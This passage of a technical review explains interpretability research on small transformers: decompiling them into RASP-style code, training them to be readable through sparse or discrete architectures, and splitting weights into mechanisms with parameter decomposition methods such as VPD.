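- Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does.
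- **Select** compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, as an attention head's queries and keys do.
- **Aggregate** averages the values at the marked positions, as the head does when it moves information.

For example, a program can compute what fraction of the tokens so far are "a". On the input "aba", an elementwise operation first turns the tokens into 1, 0 and 1. Select marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. Aggregate then averages the marked values in each row:

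$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{bmatrix},\ [1,0,1]\ \longrightarrow\ \big[1,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac23\big].$$

Another operation counts the marks in each row. If select marks pairs of equal tokens, the counts for "banana" are 1, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3, the number of times each letter occurs in the word.

Weiss and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to imitate one of their programs, penalising it for wrong answers and for attention that differed from the program's. It reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. They didn't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody can write one in any programming language.

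### From code to weights and back

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler works out which values each variable can take, then translates each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select–aggregate pair into an attention head. It assigns these parts to layers and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. A program like the one above, for the letter "x", compiles to a model whose residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction.

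Compiled models come with a correct description of how they work, so they can serve as training data for a decompiler. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* explains that describing an existing transformer is hard, but generating random programs and compiling them gives as many pairs of code and weights as needed. Thurnherr and Riesen trained a transformer on such pairs in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024). This decompiler recovered the exact program for over 30 per cent of the test models, and over 70 per cent of its programs computed the right function.

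But compiled weights are unusually easy to read. No two variables share a dimension, the models have no layer normalisation, and their attention is all-or-nothing, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Ordinary training produces none of these properties. Baker's thesis *Inverse Tracr* therefore went on to compress compiled models, which made them less sparse and their computations harder to identify.

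*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for turning networks trained in the ordinary way into Python code, but the networks are recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores what it needs from earlier tokens in a single hidden vector. To add two binary numbers from right to left, for instance, it only has to store the carry. The method looks for a way to write the hidden vector as a few integers or bits, records how these change with each token, and searches for short formulas that fit the changes. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed to solve when asked to write a program. A transformer is harder to treat this way because it has no single small memory, and each position can use information from all the earlier ones.

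### Rewriting a transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) take small transformers trained in the ordinary way, rewrite each model in full as a program, then remove as much of the program as they can.

The target language is a dialect called D-RASP. Its select operation gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and its aggregate operation turns the scores into attention weights exactly as a transformer does. Its project operation turns a variable into output scores. Every program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself.

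Layer normalisation stands in the way of an exact translation. Before a head or MLP reads the residual stream *x*, the model subtracts the average of its entries and divides by their spread σ. The spread depends on everything in the stream at once, so the stream's parts can't be followed separately. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant γ′:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta\ \ \Rightarrow\ \ (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta .$$

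If this barely changes the model's outputs, the rest of the translation is exact. Let *t* stand for a token and *p* for a position, each written as a vector with a single 1, and let *E* and *P* be the matrices that embed them. Leaving normalisation aside, a first-layer head compares positions *i* and *j* with the score

$$(Et_i+Pp_i)^{\top}Q^{\top}K\,(Et_j+Pp_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each combination of token and position. One of them is

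$$t_i^{\top}\big(E^{\top}Q^{\top}K E\big)\,t_j ,$$

and the matrix in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The model's hidden dimensions, which usually have no clear meaning, have disappeared from it. Each of the four terms becomes one select line. A model with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines, in which the MLP is still an unexplained function.

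The program grows very quickly with each layer because every path through the model gets its own variable. In a model with four heads per layer, each head produces a new version of every existing variable, so 2 variables become 10. At a later stage, Huang and colleagues split the MLP into one piece per variable, which doubles the total to 20. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of select lines, which compare variables in pairs, by roughly a hundred.

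| Part of the model | Variables available at the start | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| Layer 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Output | 20,000 | 20,002 |
| **Total** | | **16,201,616** |

An exact translation of this length is no more readable than the weights.

### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues train a gate for each connection, much as edge pruning does. In their method, a closed gate supplies a learned constant instead of a value from a corrupted prompt. The constant is the same at every token position, so the result doesn't depend on where something occurs in the input. They train the constants that replace layer normalisation at the same time.

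The method first prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs. Each connection stands for many lines, so the method never writes out all 16 million. It then expands the remaining connections into separate paths and prunes again, and finally prunes the individual terms of the attention scores.

The last step makes the surviving lines readable. The researchers try replacing each learned matrix and MLP with simple operations, or primitives, from a library, such as "the key equals the query", "the key is one position before the query" and "keep only the largest entry". If none fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers. If none fits an MLP, they list example inputs and their effects on the output.

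They count decompilation as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs. A match requires the same prediction at every position that counted in training, so one different token in a copied string makes the whole string a mismatch. They repeat the pruning with different penalties on open gates and choose the shortest program that meets the 90 per cent threshold.

A person still has to interpret most of the code. Primitives replaced only 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the projections and 19 per cent of the MLP operations in the published programs. The replacements can also reduce accuracy. They lowered the match from 94 to 86 per cent in one program for counting upwards, and from 92 to 80 per cent in another for a task with three interleaved strings. Those two programs met the criterion before the final simplification but not after it.

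### A program for copying

The clearest result comes from a model with two layers and one head per layer, trained to copy a string in which no token occurs twice. By the same count as above, its full translation has 132 lines. The extracted program has seven, shown here with simpler names:

```
1  s1       = select(query: position, key: position,
                     if key is query - 1)
2  previous = aggregate(s1, token)
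3  s2       = select(query: token, key: previous,
                     if key equals query)
4  found    = aggregate(s2, token)
5  copy     = project(found), ignoring special markers
6  default  = constant scores that favour the end marker
7  output   = softmax(copy + default)
```

Line 3 has an exception for special markers such as the separator between the original string and its copy. At a marker, the program looks for positions whose previous token is the start marker. Suppose the string is "7 3 5":

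| Position | Token | Previous | Match found at | Found | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | – | – | – |
| 1 | 7 | start | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | – | – | – |
| 4 | separator | 5 | 0 and 1 | start and 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | separator | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | separator | end |

Lines 1 and 2 store the previous token at each position. The start marker can attend only to itself, so it stores "start". Predictions matter only from the separator onwards. There, lines 3 and 4 find two matches and retrieve an equal mixture of the start marker and 7. Line 5 ignores the marker, which leaves 7 with the highest score.

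At positions 5 and 6, the same two lines work as an ordinary induction head and retrieve 3 and then 5. At position 7, the token that followed 5 in the original string is the separator, which line 5 ignores, so no ordinary token gets a high score. The constant in line 6 then determines the output, and the copy ends.

Unlike in the earlier work on induction heads, the procedure was recovered from the weights automatically, and it includes rules for starting and stopping. The same instructions apply to every string, which isn't possible with a circuit tied to token positions. The program matched the model on 94 per cent of strings. The tests covered lengths up to 150 tokens, the maximum for a string without repeats because the vocabulary has 150 ordinary tokens.

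Other tasks have no such limit. In a plain-language account of the work, Bakalova (2026) calls the recovered algorithms universal, meaning that they aren't tied to particular templates or input lengths. This is true of the code, but the models can't process text longer than their fixed table of positions, and the tests stopped at 150 tokens.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues wanted to test a conjecture that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues made in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023). The conjecture is that transformers tend to stay correct on inputs longer than any seen in training, which is called length generalisation, if a short RASP program can solve the task at every length. Evidence for this had come from comparing tasks with and without short programs, which didn't show that the trained models run those programs.

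Huang and colleagues trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and counting, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the formal languages, the model had to mark every symbol that could come next. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150.

| Tasks | Length-generalising | Of these, decompiled | Not length-generalising | Of these, decompiled |
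|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The four-layer model with a translation of 16,201,616 lines was one of the successes. It finds the most frequent letter in a string, and pruning left three lines of code, which average the tokens so far, use each letter's frequency as its output score, and apply softmax. A one-layer model trained on the same task began with 56 lines and ended with an equivalent program. Ten more one-layer models, trained from different random seeds, gave seven different pruned graphs but only one program, because the code doesn't record which head performs the computation.

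Decompiling sometimes produced different programs for the same task. Huang and colleagues decompiled a model that copies strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, first at training step 3,300 and again at the end of training. The model copied almost perfectly both times. The earlier program compares the current and previous tokens separately and adds the two scores. In the later program, an MLP combines three neighbouring tokens into a single variable before the comparison.

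These successes are good evidence for the conjecture, because anyone can run the programs and compare them with the models. They also come closer to meeting the definition of a recovered program than any other results on ordinary transformers, though only for single artificial tasks.

### Does failure mean there is no program?

Huang and colleagues go further and interpret the failures as evidence about the models. They argue that a model that doesn't generalise to longer inputs probably relies on heuristics, so it has no short program to extract. Some of the failures fit this explanation well. For example, the model trained on binary addition got only half the sums right even at the lengths it was trained on, so we shouldn't expect to extract a short addition program from it.

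The failures on models that do generalise are harder to explain this way. Four of the languages consist of balanced brackets nested at most 2, 3, 4 and 12 deep, respectively. The program for depth 4 counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket if any are unclosed, and the end of the string if none are. Changing the four to a three gives an equally short program for depth 3. The method decompiled the models for the other three depths. It failed on the depth-3 model, which was correct at every tested length, because that model's layer normalisation couldn't be made linear.

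The model may still not use the bracket-counting program. It could use another method, or it could count with the help of normalisation, which D-RASP has no operation for. We can't tell which from the failure. Normalisation also mattered in the other four generalising models that failed. One of these failures has a possible theoretical explanation. To recognise its language, the model has to remember whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 0, and C-RASP, the dialect most closely tied to length generalisation, can't express that language.

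The requirement to match the model on long inputs also causes some failures. Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest inputs, and tried to match them only up to 50. Three then met the criterion. These models evidently had simpler descriptions within the range where they worked, but the original test also required the program to reproduce their erratic answers on longer inputs. The other three still failed, which fits the researchers' interpretation better.

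The link is also looser when the random seed varies. The table gives three of the eight tasks on which Huang and colleagues trained ten models each:

| Task | Models that length-generalised | Models decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
| Copying a string backwards | 8 | 9 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |

At least three models decompiled without generalising, and at least three generalised without decompiling.

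Huang and colleagues checked whether the linear normalisation was the only obstacle. When they kept the original normalisation and pruned only whole components, most of the failed models still needed a large share of their connections. This makes a short hidden program less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the gradient-based search can miss a small set of connections that work together. A failed decompilation therefore shows only that this search didn't find a short enough program in this language, whereas a successful one produces a program that others can test.

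### What stands between this and a language model

Huang and colleagues didn't apply the method to language models. They think a whole language model probably couldn't be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data includes so much grammar and world knowledge. They find it plausible that language models contain separate short programs for particular tasks, and give induction heads as an example, but leave the question to future work.

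Normalisation may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, because researchers have fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to work without ordinary layer normalisation, with little loss of performance. The method for turning a transformer into code also assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector, as GPT-2 does. Most newer models represent position differently.

Size is a more serious problem. By the same line-counting rule, a model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers and 12 heads per layer would start with more than 10^26 lines, even without splitting its MLPs. Pruning in stages avoids writing out every line, but it works only if the early stages remove most of the model. That is a reasonable hope when a model has learned one task. For a language model, researchers would first have to choose a task and a set of inputs, and the resulting program would be valid only for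 those inputs.

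## Does it help to train models to be readable?

An ordinary transformer is hard to turn into code partly because it isn't trained to be readable. Some researchers restrict the model before or during training so that what it learns is easier to read.

### Models that convert into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a transformer that converts directly into Python. Each attention head and MLP writes its output to its own dimensions of the residual stream, so variables never overlap. A head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table pairs each query value with one key value, and the head copies the value variable from the nearest position with the matching key. Other heads count the matching positions instead. Each MLP is a lookup table.

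Gradient descent can't choose between separate options, because there is nothing in between to adjust. During training, the model therefore uses a weighted mixture of the options. Leaving out some random noise that the method adds, an option with score φᵢ gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{\varphi_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\varphi_j/\tau}},$$

where τ is called the temperature. If two options have scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 58 and 42 per cent at a temperature of 3, but the first gets over 99.99 per cent at 0.1. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature during training, then keep only the best option for each choice and print the result as code.

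On five of seven algorithmic tasks with short inputs, the programs got more than 99 per cent of output tokens right. They did much worse with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting their accuracy was over 50 percentage points lower than that of ordinary transformers. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find.

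The code isn't always easy to understand either. A program for sorting up to eight tokens had about 300 lines and used various heuristics. For example, if the input contained a 1, one head made 1 a likelier output for early positions, and it did the same with 4 for later positions.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found that the usual score, the share of tokens that are correct, had made some of these programs look much better than they are. These are results for their best models before they improved the training data:

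| Task | Correct tokens | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add two numbers | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Even the counting program, which had a perfect score, could be wrong. Given seven 4s, it returned 6 instead of 7 at every position. Its readable code helped to find the fault by showing that the program had counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7, because no training example had a count that high. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models. They confirmed the repair by testing all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols, and the new models were right on every one.

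They had less success with the ranking programs, each over 2,000 lines long. They could explain particular mistakes, such as a correct count that lowered the score of the right answer, but they didn't recover the whole algorithm. The programs give the model's output for every input, but they meet only half of the definition of a recovered program because nobody can follow them as a whole.

### The Discrete Transformer

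In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aim for shorter programs. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP typically reads two numbers and outputs one. As in Transformer Programs, training starts with mixtures and gradually lowers the temperature.

The researchers then extract a program in two steps. They test whether each head always looks back a fixed distance, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs. One model had to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1. Its extracted code contained awkward constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but simplified to

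$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}.$$

This gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones.

The benchmark has 29 tasks. The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their accuracy was 0.98 and 0.99 on two others, but 0.67 on division by 3 and 0.02 on a simulation of magnetic motion. The other five tasks involve continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, and the typical errors were below 0.01. The earlier method for recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box* solved 21 of the same 24 whole-number tasks but can't handle continuous quantities.

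The choice of tasks favours the method. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules they couldn't write with the operations available to symbolic regression. They also say that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer, so a model of fixed depth may have no single program that works for every length.

### Removing most of the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) impose a looser restriction that still allows a model to learn language. They train a transformer similar to GPT-2 on Python code, but force most of its weights to be zero. After every training step, they keep the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in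 a thousand is nonzero.

A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. This discourages superposition, in which a model spreads a concept over many neurons.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. They trained gates much as edge pruning does, but put them on individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream. A closed gate replaces an activation with its average over the training data. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. Each gate has the same setting at every token position, so the circuit isn't tied to a fixed arrangement of tokens.

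The clearest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The tokenizer treats an opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, so `print("hello` has three important parts:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| `print` | inactive | inactive |
| `("` | positive | positive |
| `hello` | inactive | inactive |

The first MLP has a quote detector neuron, which is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, and a quote-type neuron, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark. The head then copies a positive value if the mark is double, which raises the score of `")`, or a negative value if it is single, which raises the score of `')`.

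The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges in total, so a person can also inspect most of their connections to the rest of the model. Unlike an attribution graph, the circuit shows why the head attends where it does.

Averaged over the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they ablated only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

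### Do the circuits predict new behaviour?

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. We can therefore predict from the circuit that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

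The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also put unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list, which made the sparse model close the list with two brackets. Predicting these errors is a better test of a circuit than measuring its size, because the errors occur in the unpruned model on inputs outside the original task.

However, they examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on short stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 per cent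 accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for predicting "he" or "she".

Pruning could also find the wrong circuit for a real task. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name works equally well. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent on those sentences.

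Drori replaced closed nodes with zeros instead of averages, which gave smaller circuits but, as Drori concedes, may have made them less faithful. The results are a strong reason not to trust small circuits found by pruning, but they don't undermine sparse training itself or the bracket circuit's successful predictions.

### Can single weights be interpreted?

Researchers can also try to interpret each remaining weight in a sparse model without choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short Python function that should identify the places where the weight matters.

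To test the function, they remove the weight everywhere except where the function says it matters. If *L*₀ is the original loss, *L*₁ the loss without the weight and *L*_f the loss with the weight restored only at those places, the function's recovery is

$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_1 - L_0}.$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only at the positions selected by a predictive function lowers the loss to 2.001. This recovers 90 per cent of the effect. Restoring the weight only at the other positions should recover little. The function passes if the selected positions recover at least 75 per cent of the effect, the others recover at most 25 per cent, and the selected positions make up no more than half of the total. To count as robust, the function must also pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

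| Model | Pass on the original text | Robust on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover samples of nonzero weights from the MLP layers. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Most of the dense controls' apparent successes disappear on new text, so testing on it matters.

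One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that detects numbers has separate input weights for numbers with one, two and three digits. But 85 per cent of the sampled weights in the best model had no robust description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, so they are closer to a list of features than to a program.

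### Bridges to an existing model

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed for dense blocks of numbers. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in late 2026.

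Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before each attention layer and MLP. The training rewards accurate translation. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through.

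A researcher can then find a circuit in the sparse model, change one of its nodes and transfer the change to the dense model. If the node's activation is *a* on the actual prompt and *a′* on a contrasting one, the change to the dense model's activation is

$$\Delta h = s\,(a' - a)\,d,$$

where *d* is the direction that the bridge assigns to the node and *s* is a strength between 0 and 1.

In one test, researchers changed the quote-type signal from double to single, and the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In another, they changed a signal for lines that should end in a colon, and the dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

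Both tests used four-layer models. Like steering with a dictionary latent, they show that the dense model has a direction with roughly the expected effect, but not that it computes the quote type in the same way or uses the same few connections. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a second model by approximating an existing model's weight matrices as products of sparse ones.

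### Stand-ins for the models in use

One objection is that a readable model tells us little about the models people use. Gao and colleagues agree that nobody is likely to train a leading model with sparse weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the team calls interpretable pretraining a downside of the approach, accepted because it makes the circuits so clean.

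The restrictions can also change which algorithm a model learns. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Discrete Transformer to output the larger of two numbers, it normally used an MLP to calculate the answer. When they removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to select the larger number. Both models solve the task, so finding an algorithm in a readable model doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would learn the same one.

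Gao and colleagues reply that sparse models could serve as model organisms, simple systems that researchers study to learn about more complex ones, as biologists do with fruit flies. This works if sparse and dense models learn similar circuits. Both kinds of model make the bracket error, which is some evidence that they do. They also have trouble predicting largely the same tokens, but that could be true even if they used different methods.

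There is a stronger case for using readable models to test interpretability methods. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. The model's neurons are much easier to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss. Each neuron also adds a known vector to the residual stream, so the paper could test whether dictionary learning recovers those vectors. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average match was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder.

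This supports using transcoders, but the transcoder had unusually favourable conditions. It had as many latents as the MLP had neurons, allowed the same number to be active, and reproduced the MLP's output with only 1 per cent error. It still didn't recover the model's own units exactly, and Korznikov and colleagues could discover this only because they knew what those units were.

A circuit found in a sparse model is a hypothesis about how a dense model works, and researchers still have to test it. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. The result would explain at most the dense model's behaviour on those inputs, and only if the bridges preserve both the features the dense model represents and how it computes its answers.

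## Can a model's weights be split into mechanisms?

Learned dictionaries are stand-ins too. A transcoder, for example, approximates an MLP with a different kind of function. It may have ten times as many latents as the MLP has neurons, and each latent has its own threshold, so the transcoder can compute things that the MLP can't. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that an explanation built from such stand-ins is hard to relate to the weights and nonlinearities the model actually uses. Even when a latent is correct, a researcher can't tell from it which weights to change. A replacement that works on one kind of text may also fail on another.

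Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. It writes them as a sum of simple pieces, few of which the model needs on any one input. Here is a tiny example:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first piece reads an input's first number and writes twice its value in the second position. The second piece reads the second number and writes it in the first position. For the input (3, 0), the output is (0, 6) with or without the second piece, so the network doesn't need that piece on this input. There are infinitely many other ways to split the same matrix, and the hard part is finding a split that matches how the network works.

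### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) is the earliest of three related methods. Each APD component is a full set of weights for the network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that APD trains these components to add up to the original weights. On each input, APD keeps only the components with the highest attributions active, where attributions are estimates of the components' influence on the output. Storing the components takes a lot of memory. For a model with 67 million weights, a thousand components would contain 67 billion numbers.

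*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a less computationally demanding method, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece is the product of two vectors, one for the direction it reads and one for the direction it writes. For a 768-by-3,072 matrix, a full component needs about 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one piece needs 3,840. SPD also trains a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each input, and tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces.

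Random removal was too weak a test. By searching deliberately, Bushnaq and colleagues still found removals that made the model's output worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes this search part of the training. Goodfire published it in May 2026.

### How VPD works

VPD trains the pieces and the importance network together:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder Δ:
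$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$
There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
2. The importance network reads the model's activations and gives each piece a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 0 means that removing the piece should not affect the output.
3. Each piece is multiplied by a mask
$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c ,$$
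where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays in full. A piece with importance 0 can stay, disappear or shrink by any amount.
4. VPD chooses the values of *r* in two ways. One set is random. An adversary chooses the other, using gradients to make the masked model's predictions as different as possible from the original's.
5. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance network to reduce both differences while using as few pieces as possible.

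The full loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | changed predictions under the adversary's masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changed predictions under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | needing many pieces at one position | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | pieces that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | a large Δ | 10,000,000 |

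The frequency term is there because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one piece. It gives one piece that is important on half of all tokens a larger penalty than two pieces, each important on a quarter, get combined.

The model must tolerate every combination of removals because the effects of the unimportant pieces can cancel out when all of them are removed at once. Suppose one piece raises an output score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a test that only removed them together. But the score changes by 3 if either is removed alone, so VPD has to count both as important.

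This requirement also rules out a lookup table, with a separate piece for every text in the training data. Each piece would be chosen to give the right output on its text and called important only there. The table would look perfect with all the other pieces removed, but it fails when some of them stay switched on.

If the requirement held fully, we could combine explanations of different texts, because the pieces needed for one text and those needed for another would together still give the right output on both. This isn't guaranteed for attribution graphs built from latents.

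### A test on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embeddings. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972. On average, 205 were important at each position.

The table shows the model's loss under different masks, with the remainder left out. The last column gives the share of its original pretraining that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

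| Masks | Loss | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row mainly shows that the pieces add up to the original weights. The fourth row is a better test of the short explanation, and it shows that the explanation leaves out much of the model's ability. The dictionary for GPT-4 scored about 10 per cent on a similar measure when it replaced activations at only one layer, but the models are so different that the comparison is rough.

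The adversarial results are worse. The researchers let the adversary search for longer and measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary had therefore made the model much worse than uniform guessing by altering only pieces that were supposed not to matter.

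This doesn't prove that the decomposition is wrong, because an unlimited adversary would break even a good one. Suppose 400 unused pieces each shift an output score by 0.05, half of them up and half down. Normally the shifts cancel, but an adversary that removes only the downward ones raises the score by 10. To make such noise harder to exploit, the test used the same choices for a whole batch of 128 texts, but the decomposition still collapsed. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make it much more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough for explanations of single texts to combine into an explanation of the model.

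### Pieces compared with transcoders

With the usual training for each method, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did for the same number of active units. However, VPD learns to match the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match each MLP's output. The best transcoders trained on the final output raised the loss less than VPD did, for example by 0.23 compared with 0.42.

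Those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations at every layer. When they were given activations containing errors from earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in either case. The transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each MLP does.

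VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Its number of live pieces hardly changed when the researchers gave it eight times as much capacity, while transcoders used nearly all the extra latents.

The decomposition was less consistent across random seeds. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the closest matches between runs averaged 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.81 for the decoder directions of ordinary transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

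### Attention across several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, although a model can spread one computation over several heads. VPD splits a layer's query, key, value and output matrices without first dividing them into heads, so it isn't restricted to studying single heads.

In the second layer of the test model, one of the six heads looks like a standard previous-token head. It gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, but other heads in the layer also attend to that token. VPD found one query piece and one key piece responsible for this shared behaviour, each important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. The two raise attention scores in several heads, most strongly at short distances. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query pieces had little effect.

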